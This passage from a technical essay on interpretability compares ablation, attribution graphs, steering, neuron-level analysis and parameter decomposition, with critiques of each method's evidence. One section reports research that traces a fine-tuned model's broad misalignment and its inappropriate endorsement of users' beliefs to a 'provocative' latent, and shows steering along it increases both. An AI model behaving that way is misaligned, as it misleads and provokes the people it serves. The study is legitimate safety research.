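and both coefficients are 1. Their sum is 2, well above the limit, so a small change in either has no effect and both gradients are zero. Removing one part also changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing both brings it down to 0. A researcher who tests the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

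Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual values. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each part gets 0.5 and the attributions add up to the output. But the method gives the same answer for y = z₁z₂, where the output requires both parts:

| Output, with both coefficients at 1 | Coefficient × gradient | Integrated gradients | Drop after removing one | Drop after removing both |
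|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(z₁ + z₂, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| z₁z₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Either part alone is enough to produce the output in the first row, while both are required in the second. Integrated gradients can't distinguish the two cases. Ablating one part at a time shows whether a part is necessary but misses the redundancy in the first row.

Ablating parts in groups solves the problem of redundancy in principle, but an activation with 300 active parts has 44,850 pairs to test, and redundancy may involve more than two parts. Redundancy is a realistic concern for sparse autoencoders, where feature splitting can spread one concept over several latents.

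### What each intervention tests

Ablation tests whether the output needed a part. The reverse experiment, preservation, removes everything except the chosen parts and tests whether they are sufficient. Steering tests whether adding a part to the existing activation is enough to change the output, whether or not the part was there before. Swapping replaces a part's value with its value on another input, so it tests whether that difference is enough to change the answer. None of them tests specificity, which requires checking that other outputs stay the same. (The experiment on neurons for the days of the week did check, by recording the logits for all seven days.)

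Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests whether swapping a feature's value changes the intended attribute and leaves others unchanged. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language. To test a candidate for the "continent" feature, they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but set the feature to its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". They then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

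The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new value, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay correct. The final score is the average of the two. As with the causal editing score discussed earlier, an edit that does nothing gets 0.5. So does an edit that replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's, because it scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso. Because these opposite failures can produce the same final score, the Cause and Iso scores should be reported separately.

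Swaps have the advantage of setting a feature to a value that occurred on a real input, whereas most other interventions use values that no real input produces. The swapped value's combination with the rest of the activation may still be new. The J-space swaps lost some of this advantage by rescaling all the changes to the same size.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may be impossible if the model doesn't store two attributes separately. A city's country determines its continent, for instance. They also point out that their procedure for autoencoders replaces the activation with its reconstruction, so the edit also deletes the reconstruction error. The larger the error, the less the result applies to the original model.

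The usual remedy is to add the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe this version, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. If we change one latent's coefficient from z to α and restore the error, everything else cancels:

new activation = x + (α − z)d

Adding the reconstruction error back ensures that the intervention changes only the chosen component. But in a Paris–Tokyo swap, that error still comes from the sentence about Paris and may contain information about France that the dictionary missed. This can prevent the swap from changing the answer even if the component was identified correctly, but deleting the error damages the activation.

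### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers use attribution graphs to trace an output back through several layers. They usually replace each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the output logits and the reconstruction errors. Each link's weight measures the direct effect of one node on another.

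*CLT-Forge* (2026) gives the weight between two latents as the product of the first latent's decoder vector, a Jacobian that carries it to the later layer, and the second latent's encoder vector. The calculation holds the network's nonlinear steps fixed at their values on the current input, so the effects can be summed. It can therefore be used to trace what passed through an attention module, but not to determine why the module attended where it did.

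The error nodes make the graph match the original model exactly, but only on the input used to calculate them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the resulting "local replacement model", in which each transcoder comes with a correction equal to the difference between its output and the true MLP output. The graph treats these corrections as constants, but ablating a latent in an early layer of the real model can change the errors in later layers. Checking the graph's predictions therefore requires interventions on the original model.

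Two scores measure how much of the computation passes through error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence carried from the input tokens to the output along paths that contain no error nodes.

In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four transcoder designs had a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. With the same number of active latents, a design that allocates them layer by layer scored 0.894 and 0.577. Even with the best design, about 38% of the influence passed through at least one unexplained term. Completeness can be much higher than the replacement score because errors accumulate along a path. If 10% of the influence came from errors at each of five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59%,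 would avoid errors altogether.

The graphs that people read can omit more than this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential latents, then keeps enough nodes to cover 80% of the influence and enough links to cover 98%. The scores also depend on the input, so scores from different sets of prompts are hard to compare. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose with conversation length, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work.

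A high replacement score doesn't show the parts are meaningful. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the MLP's own neurons as nodes. With all the neurons included, the score is 1.0 because nothing is left to reconstruct, but many neurons are polysemantic. With only 10 to 100 units active, the public Gemmascope transcoders scored higher than a sparse selection of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

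### Different targets, different parts

An attribution graph explains a single number, usually the logit of the next token. A network can represent toxic language and still produce a harmless word, so a graph for that word may omit the parts that represent toxicity. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) therefore also built graphs for the score of a linear probe, then removed latents that appeared in only one of the two graphs.

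For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the latents found only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the logit's graph changed the token in every case but moved the probe score by only 0.7. The effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's latents lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the token 25% of the time. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe's latents had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

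These results show why a claim that a part of the network matters needs to state the target it matters for. They are weaker evidence that the network has two separate mechanisms, because the researchers selected latents that appear in only one graph, which favours finding a separation. Latents that appeared in both graphs also had large effects. None of the four conditions removes an equally large random set of latents, so the changed tokens could partly reflect general damage to the network.

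### Attributions that add up exactly

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids error terms by carrying a decomposition forward through the real network. It splits each activation into components, such as one for each input token, and passes every component through the remaining layers. It holds the attention scores and neuron values fixed at those of the original run, so the components always add up to the real activation, and their contributions to a logit add up to the real logit.

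The exact total still depends on a rule for dividing the output of each MLP neuron. If component m has overlap aₘ with the neuron's input weights, its share is

exp(aₘ) / (sum of exp(a) over all components)

This softmax rule gives every component a positive share. Suppose one component has an overlap of 2 with a neuron and ten others have no overlap. The first gets 42% of the credit, and the other ten share the remaining 58% even though they did nothing to activate the neuron. As with weights that sum to one, shares that add up to 100% can still be wrong.

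Hong and colleagues tested the attributions by masking input tokens. On two sets of prompts, masking the tokens their method scored highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking the top tokens from the other methods they compared. Restoring only the top tokens gave similar results for all methods.

In tests of DePass, placing false statements before factual questions cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified as contributing most to a direction for untruthfulness raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for TACS, an older method that masked the same number of tokens. DePass did better than TACS in ten of twelve comparisons across six models. This is evidence that DePass finds influential tokens, but the experiments don't test whether it assigns the right amounts to named concepts.

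### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

The methods so far decompose an activation first and then determine which parts affect the output. CODEC, the method introduced in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), instead first calculates how much each hidden unit contributes to the output and then decomposes those contributions.

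They applied it to ResNet50 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to attribute the network's highest logit to the units of a hidden layer. They then summed the contributions within each channel, a set of units that apply the same filter across the image, to get a list of one contribution per channel.

Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these lists from parts they call modes, with about three times as many modes as channels. The modes and their coefficients were non-negative, so each mode is a group of channels that tend to support the network's prediction together. On average across layers, the reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in the contributions, and the same procedure explained 84% for activations.

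A ReLU keeps activations from being negative, but a strongly active unit can still lower a logit. Melander and colleagues found that positive and negative contributions were closely linked in early layers and became more independent in later ones. However, they analysed only the positive contributions to find the modes, so the modes in the non-negative dictionary describe what supported a prediction but not what opposed it.

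The modes were interpreted by correlating each mode's coefficients with whether an image belonged to each of the 1,000 classes. Modes learned from contributions matched classes better than modes learned from activations, especially in intermediate layers. They also matched classes better than single channels did.

Part of this advantage comes from how the method defines contributions. Suppose two images have nearly identical activations, (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and the logit for "panda" equals the first entry while the logit for "violin" equals the second. The highest logit is "panda" for the first image and "violin" for the second, so the contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Choosing the highest logit as the target turns a small difference between the activations into a complete separation by class. Melander and colleagues correctly say that training used no class labels, but the contributions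 already reflect the class the network predicted.

The interventions are more informative. For each class, the researchers found the mode that correlated best with the class and removed the channels with the highest weights in that mode. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the best two modes for the spider class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that recognised almost nothing except black widows. Across the 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than activation modes, and ablation needed fewer channels.

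This evidence is unusually complete because it covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity, but it applies only to groups of channels. The researchers removed whole channels rather than a mode's contribution to one image, so they didn't test whether the coefficients give the right amounts. On a vision transformer, contribution modes again beat activation modes, but ablation worked less well than on ResNet50. Melander and colleagues suggest that adding up contributions over all positions may suit transformers less.

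### Finding the latents behind an unwanted behaviour

Attribution can also narrow down which latents to test by steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI wanted to find the latents that cause a model to misbehave, but their autoencoders typically have two million latents, too many to test one by one. An earlier method selected the latents whose activity changed most during fine-tuning, but a large change in activity doesn't necessarily affect the model's behaviour.

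They started with a model that had become broadly misaligned from fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of completions from prompts that sometimes led to bad answers and sometimes to acceptable ones. For each latent, they subtracted its attribution to one completion from its attribution to the other, which tends to cancel effects common to both, and averaged the differences across pairs. They chose the 100 latents with the largest average differences as candidates.

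The researchers then tested the candidates by steering, subtracting each latent's direction in the misaligned model and adding it in a separate model without the problem. GPT-5 graded the results. More of these candidates than of the 100 latents chosen by activity changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. For comparison, they also showed the typical range of effects from random latents. The same pattern appeared in a second study, which used 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs inappropriately.

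The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It also had the strongest steering effect towards the bad behaviour of any candidate, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in inappropriate endorsement. This agreement between attribution and steering is good evidence that attribution can find latents that influence a behaviour.

What this latent represents is less clear. GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political argumentation, but the model's steered output as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. A label based only on the activating texts would probably have missed the latent's role in the misbehaviour.

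They also distinguish attribution from choosing latents by gradient alone. The gradient shows which latents *could* promote a completion, including inactive ones. Attribution multiplies the gradient by how far the activation lies from the average in the latent's direction, so it estimates which latents *did* promote the completion. For the same reason, they recommend calculating attribution on text the model wrote itself.

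### Comparisons with simple baselines

An SAE latent may affect the output and still be a poor way to detect or control a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemmascope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

In the detection test, a method had to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in another sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while each method tried to introduce the concept. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic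 mean of the three. The averages were:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Using labelled examples to choose a latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the failure seems to come from bad labels. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract concepts. But counting words, which requires no access to the model's internals, scored almost as well, so a high detection score is weak evidence about what the model represents.

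How well a method detected a concept was also a poor guide to how well it steered. The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer, and the better-chosen latents steered slightly worse than the original ones. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it may not be one that later layers respond to.

Jørgensen and Hansen obtained much better steering from SAEs. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sites, the scores came close to those AxBench reports for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. Prompting still did better overall.

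Some of the improvement came from choosing better latents, since the selected ones also beat random latents when both kept their original labels. The result shows that SAEs can steer using a small group of well-chosen latents, but it doesn't show that a typical latent's label describes its effect.

### Steering cannot show what was there

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering could confirm a latent's true label. Steering can show what the network does when someone adds the latent, but it doesn't establish whether the latent was present in the original run or what it meant there.

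Suppose a model writes legal language whenever the second entry of its activation exceeds 0.5. Ordinary French has the activation (1, 0). Adding one unit of e2 gives (1, 1), and the model switches to legal French. The steering works even though the original activation contained no legal language.

The dictionary's properties can also predict which latents will steer well. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each latent's part lies to other parts in the dictionary. This measure, which doesn't require running the language model, partly predicted how much steering a latent would need, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.55. On Qwen3-8B, it predicted only whether a latent could steer at all, and the signal was weaker in deep layers of both models. Since the measure doesn't involve any particular input, a latent's ability to steer can't be evidence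 that it was active on a given input.

To test what an activation originally contained, researchers have to use the original coefficient. If an autoencoder's decomposition includes 2 units of legal language, they can remove 2 units and see whether the legal wording disappears. They can also replace the 2 with the value from a comparable text without legal language. Comparing the effects of removing 1 unit and 3 units would show whether the estimate is about the right size. These tests wouldn't settle which decomposition is correct, but they would test the claimed amount instead of an arbitrarily large change.

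### Controls for a sound test

A large enough change to an activation will disrupt almost any output, so an effect means little without a comparison. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. When researchers combine several components, the random vector must match the length of their sum. In one experiment, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) combines three nearly perpendicular latents, each with a coefficient of 10. Their sum has a length of 17.9, so a fair random vector must also have length 17.9 instead of 10.

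A random control isn't enough. Outputs on unrelated control tasks broke down in 20.8% of cases when the experiment subtracted these latents together, and in 12.5% when it subtracted one of them alone at the same total length. The random directions caused no breakdowns. Subtracting the latents damaged tasks that should not have changed, but a researcher with only the random comparison might have called it a success because the effect clearly depended on the direction. A test therefore also needs prompts and outputs unrelated to the concept.

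Random latents are a stricter comparison than random directions, because they come from the same training as the latent being tested and may affect the network more. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used them for this or a similar reason. A latent for an unrelated concept is stricter still. If adding "cooking" makes a model write legal French as often as adding "legal language" does, the label "legal language" doesn't explain the effect. Researchers who test many latents also need enough random ones to estimate how often a large effect occurs by chance. If 5% of random latents exceed some threshold, about five of every 100 candidates would exceed it even if none had a special role.

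The interventions must also act in comparable places. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* that changing one layer can have a very different effect from spreading a change of the same total size across all layers. They recommend matching the layer and the subspace as well as the size. If researchers try many strengths and keep the best, they should run the same search for the controls and compute the final scores on prompts not used in the search. AxBench, for example, chooses the strength on half of its instructions and computes scores on the other half.

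When an intervention has no effect, researchers also need a positive control, which is an edit that should work if the method works. The failed swap of "doctor" for "nurse" in the experiments on roles was such a control.

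## Would a different unit of analysis be more reliable?

An intervention can test what a part does, but the part still comes from a dictionary of directions that someone chose or trained. Some researchers instead study the network's own neurons, divide the activations into regions, split up the weights, or train a new model with named concepts built in.

### The case for neurons

Reading single neurons avoids reconstruction error, but the objection has always been that most of them seem to respond to several unrelated things.

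In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that unrelated concepts share a neuron. He works at the AI company Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made one neuron in InceptionV1 a standard example of this. The neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

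The 2020 paper also described a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one thing and comes to respond to related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call the mixture arbitrary. In an extract quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in a 2026 commentary, Cammarata describes another neuron that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

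He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but he reports that these neurons did not combine unrelated things. If so, a shortage of neurons need not produce arbitrary mixtures. However, this evidence comes from one family of image classifiers, and language models have to represent far more.

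### How many neurons have one job?

The estimates for language models have attracted the most attention, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| Model | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation captures over half the variance in the neuron's values | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 random neurons |
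| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The neuron pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

The 2023 criterion, described in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, is strict. A label whose predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with a neuron's values captures at most 49% of the variance, so it fails even if it correctly describes when the neuron is active. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools for the 2026 sample and counted neurons with one main meaning. Mowshowitz therefore objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not like-for-like. Better tools and the looser criterion probably each account for some of the rise, but the published percentages aren't enough to separate their effects.

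With 500 random neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the result depends much more on how the neurons are judged. Cammarata says the Qwen result depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one meaning. For example, strong activations of a "Titanic" neuron concern the ship, while weaker ones extend to other voyages and steam engines. A strict judge would find several meanings there, while a lenient one would find one meaning with offshoots. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

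The units also differ, because a pole is only the positive or negative side of one neuron. In Qwen3, neurons can take large values of either sign, so each has two poles to label. If 90% of poles have one function and the two sides are independent, only 81% of neurons have one function on each side, and those two functions may be unrelated. Cammarata estimates that about 7% of poles have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits preliminary and has promised a companion paper.

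*NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the counting rule matters. It uses several language-model agents to split descriptions of a neuron's behaviour into single conditions, then groups similar conditions into clusters. One neuron had separate clusters for causation and for the use of prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a version without the final refinement step found about five clusters per neuron. This doesn't refute Cammarata, because a procedure that looks for clusters may divide one broad function into several narrow ones. But if each cluster is counted as a separate meaning, far fewer neurons will appear to have only one.

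### What clean neurons would leave open

Neel Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He calls the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

It is easy to find a broad label for a neuron after seeing the examples that activate it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, describes an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and explains that all are produced in Italy. That label could be a real discovery about such a neuron, or it could be loose enough to cover almost anything. As with other labels, the test is whether it predicts responses to new examples, including ones that should leave the neuron inactive. The V-shape account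 makes such predictions. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, so "animal face" would be a worse label.

Nanda's other concern is completeness. People may understand only part of what a neuron does, and a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something harmful in combination with another. For example, if one neuron responds to V shapes and another to metal, a car front activates both, while a cat's face activates only the first. Although each neuron responds to one thing, neither value alone measures the amount of "cat". The neurons that Shafran and colleagues found for the days of the week were arranged similarly, with a core shared by all seven days.

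Clean neurons also wouldn't remove overlap from the residual stream. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons but writes into a stream of only 1,600 dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be linearly independent. We can record each neuron's value, but a later layer receives only the sum of their outputs, and many combinations of values produce the same sum. Accurate labels for every neuron wouldn't settle how to decompose that sum.

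Other critics question how much the result explains. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work internally. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since a label for when a neuron is active doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much such combinations matter. His strongest claim is that studying the network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, and he regards it as highly speculative.

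He would partly reject the demand that every neuron be labeled with a noun. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares neurons to control flow, the instructions that decide which part of a program runs next, and calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". On this view, a neuron matters for what it lets through to later layers. Establishing that effect requires interventions, because lists of strongly activating examples show only when the neuron is active.

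### Regions instead of directions

A direction extends through the whole activation space, so if one represents French, moving along it should mean "more French" wherever we start. A mixture of factor analysers doesn't assume this. It divides the activations into clusters and gives each cluster its own directions of variation, so the same direction can have different meanings in legal texts and recipes.

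The model treats each activation as if it came from a two-step process. First, choose cluster k with probability πₖ. Then generate

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the cluster's centre, the columns of Wₖ are its few local directions, and z contains the local coordinates, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The noise is independent in each dimension. Each cluster is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψₖ, where Ψₖ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. Training adjusts the centres, directions, noise variances and probabilities to make the observed activations as likely as possible.

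For a new activation, the fitted model gives two kinds of numbers. One is the probability that the activation came from each cluster. The other is its estimated position within the cluster:

ẑ = Wₖᵀ(WₖWₖᵀ + Ψₖ)⁻¹(x − μₖ)

Suppose a French cluster has its centre at (3, 0) and one local direction, (0, 1), for formality. The noise variance is 0.25 in both dimensions. For the activation (3, 1), the estimate of z is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, because the model attributes some of the distance from the centre to noise. The decomposition is "the French region, plus 0.8 units of formality".

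The cluster probabilities express confidence about which cluster produced an activation. They are not amounts, even though they are non-negative and sum to one. If we add an English cluster at (−3, 0) with the same shape and frequency as the French one, the activation (0.1, 0) lies almost exactly halfway between the two centres, yet the model gives French a probability of 92%. This doesn't mean that the activation is 92% French and 8% English.

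The local coordinates also have the rotation problem, because rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves leaves WₖWₖᵀ unchanged. The data may therefore determine a cluster's local plane but not which axis in it represents formality. Because the model assigns each activation to one cluster, a text that is both French and legal needs either its own cluster or a suitable local direction in another one.

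Shafran and colleagues tested the approach on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B in *From Directions to Regions* (2026). In localisation tests, which look for where in an activation the network stores a given variable, the mixtures did better than other unsupervised methods and were competitive with supervised ones. They also often steered the models better than sparse autoencoders did. These results support intervening on regions and suggest that a single global direction misses some of the structure in the activations.

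Steering with a region lets an experimenter move an activation towards a cluster's centre, which a direction doesn't allow, as well as along a local direction. Moving all the way to the centre replaces the activation with a typical member of the cluster, which should express the concept strongly but also deletes whatever else the activation contained. For example, moving from (3, 1) to the French centre at (3, 0) removes the formality. A higher steering score may therefore come from replacing more of the activation, and doesn't show that the cluster's probability or coordinates were correct before the change.

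### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the calculation that produces the activations. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, component c computes the dot product of x with vc and multiplies uc by the result, giving (vc · x)uc. The components must add up to the original weights, so together they can't perform a calculation that the network doesn't.

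This constraint alone leaves as much freedom as the equation x = Dz did. Suppose W copies its two-dimensional input. We can split it into a component that copies the first entry and one that copies the second, or rotate both components by 45°. Both pairs sum to W. To choose between them, the method also minimizes the number of components needed on each input. For pure French at (1, 0), the first split needs one component and the rotated split needs two. For French legal text at (1, 1), the counts are reversed. The preferred split therefore depends on how often each kind of input occurs in the data, as with sparse autoencoders.

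In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey train a small function that gives each component an importance between 0 and 1 for the current input. A component with importance 1 must stay, while one with importance 0 should be removable, fully or partly, without changing the network's output. During training, they multiply each component by a random number between its importance and 1, run the network, and penalise any change in the output. A second penalty keeps the importances low. Together, the penalties favour components that are either clearly needed or safe to remove.

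Random removal can miss failures. Suppose two components have importance 0 but contribute +5 and −5 to some output. Removing both changes nothing because they cancel, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. Multiplying each contribution by an independent random number between 0 and 1 gives an average squared error of about 4.2, compared with 25 in the worst case. The gap grows with the number of components. If the damage appears only when five particular components are on and five others are off, random on-or-off choices produce that pattern once in 1,024 trials on average.

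Adversarial parameter decomposition searches for the multipliers, within the same limits, that change the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. If a component passes this test, the network can do without it on that input, whatever happens to the other supposedly unneeded components. This is stricter than removing one part at a time, a test that redundant parts can pass. However, the search can miss the worst case, so a component may pass when it shouldn't.

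The method has successfully split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into components, only some of which are needed on any one input. This extends the approach from toy networks to real text, but Llama-3.1-8B is about 120 times larger. Scale is also a practical concern because the search adds runs of the network to every training step.

The resulting statement, "The network needed this component on this input", concerns how the network uses its weights, so it is closer to a causal claim than a sparse autoencoder's coefficient is. The importance limits how far the component can be reduced, but it doesn't measure the amount of a concept. How much the component writes is determined by vc · x. Neither number identifies what the component does, so someone still has to work that out from the inputs on which it is needed and the outputs it changes.

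### An earlier relative: per-example Fisher information

Matena and Raffel (2023) also looked for structure in the weights in *NPEFF*, but they decomposed how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, leaving the weights themselves whole. The Fisher information matrix describes this sensitivity for one example:

F(x) = average of ggᵀ, where g = ∇ log p(y | x)

The gradient is with respect to the model's parameters, and the average is over outputs y, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If we change the parameters by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predicted distributions is about ½δᵀFδ. A large diagonal entry of F means that a small change to the corresponding parameter would noticeably alter the prediction.

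The method writes each example's matrix as a non-negative sum of shared components:

F(xᵢ) ≈ zᵢ₁C₁ + zᵢ₂C₂ + …, with every z ≥ 0

If we keep only the diagonal, each F is a list of non-negative numbers and the problem is ordinary NMF. Two examples with a high coefficient for the same component depend on similar parameters, which suggests the model processes them in a similar way. Matena and Raffel checked this by changing parameters along a component and seeing whether predictions changed most on the examples with high coefficients for that component. They also applied the method to a transformer compiled from a known program, where the correct processing steps are available for comparison.

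The amounts need careful interpretation even in a very small model. Suppose a classifier's probability is p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The diagonal of its Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)(x₁², x₂²). With x₁ = 1, the first entry is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The classifier relies on the first input in both cases, but the matrix is about 25 times smaller in the second because a confident prediction changes less when the parameters change. Rescaling every matrix to the same size removes this difference, but it also removes any real difference in sensitivity. The squares also discard signs, so evidence for a class and equally strong evidence against it look the same.

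### Models with built-in concepts

The methods above explain a network after training. A developer can also train a language model whose final state is a sum of concepts. Guide Labs took this approach with Steerling-8B (2026). Its final state has the form

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts have names and labelled training examples. The model also learns unknown, unnamed concepts, and the residual is whatever neither group captures. Each concept contributes its own vector times a coefficient, as in any dictionary.

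This sum has no error because the residual is, by definition, what the concepts leave over. The next step is exact too. The logit for a token is the overlap between h and that token's row u in the output matrix, and an overlap with a sum is the sum of the overlaps:

u · h = u · known + u · unknown + u · residual

Suppose h is (3, 1) and u is (1, 1), so the logit is 4. The known concept "French" contributes (2, 0), an unknown concept (0.5, 0.5) and the residual (0.5, 0.5). Their shares of the logit are 2, 1 and 1. (The split applies to logits. Probabilities depend on the logits of all tokens together, so they don't divide in the same way.)

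One important advantage over a sparse autoencoder is that the model computes its output from this sum, so removing "French" at the final state lowers the logit by exactly 2. An autoencoder's parts are a second model's approximation, and the network never used them as separate terms.

But the arithmetic would be just as exact if the amounts or names were wrong. If the model gave "French" a coefficient of 3 instead of 2, the residual would become (−0.5, 0.5) and the shares would be 3, 1 and 0, which still add up to 4. Swapping the names "French" and "legal language" wouldn't change any of the numbers. Removing a concept at the final state doesn't test its name either, since the formula determines the size of the effect whatever the concept is called.

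Evidence that a component's name is accurate has to come from outside the sum, such as tests on French recipes and English contracts that were not in the training data. A coefficient can carry information that its label doesn't describe. It might be slightly higher for formal French than for casual French, and the output layer could use that difference to choose a more formal word. Researchers call this leakage in concept bottleneck models. Changing the coefficient and checking the generated text for unintended changes would help reveal it.

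The decomposition also covers only the state from which the model picks its next token. The layers before it are an ordinary network, and the sum doesn't explain how they produced a coefficient of 2 for "French". A concept that the model used along the way may have no term of its own at the end. Unknown concepts raise the labelling problem again, and a large residual would leave much of the output unexplained. The method also doesn't work on a model like Claude as it stands, because the guarantee comes from how the developer built and trained the network.
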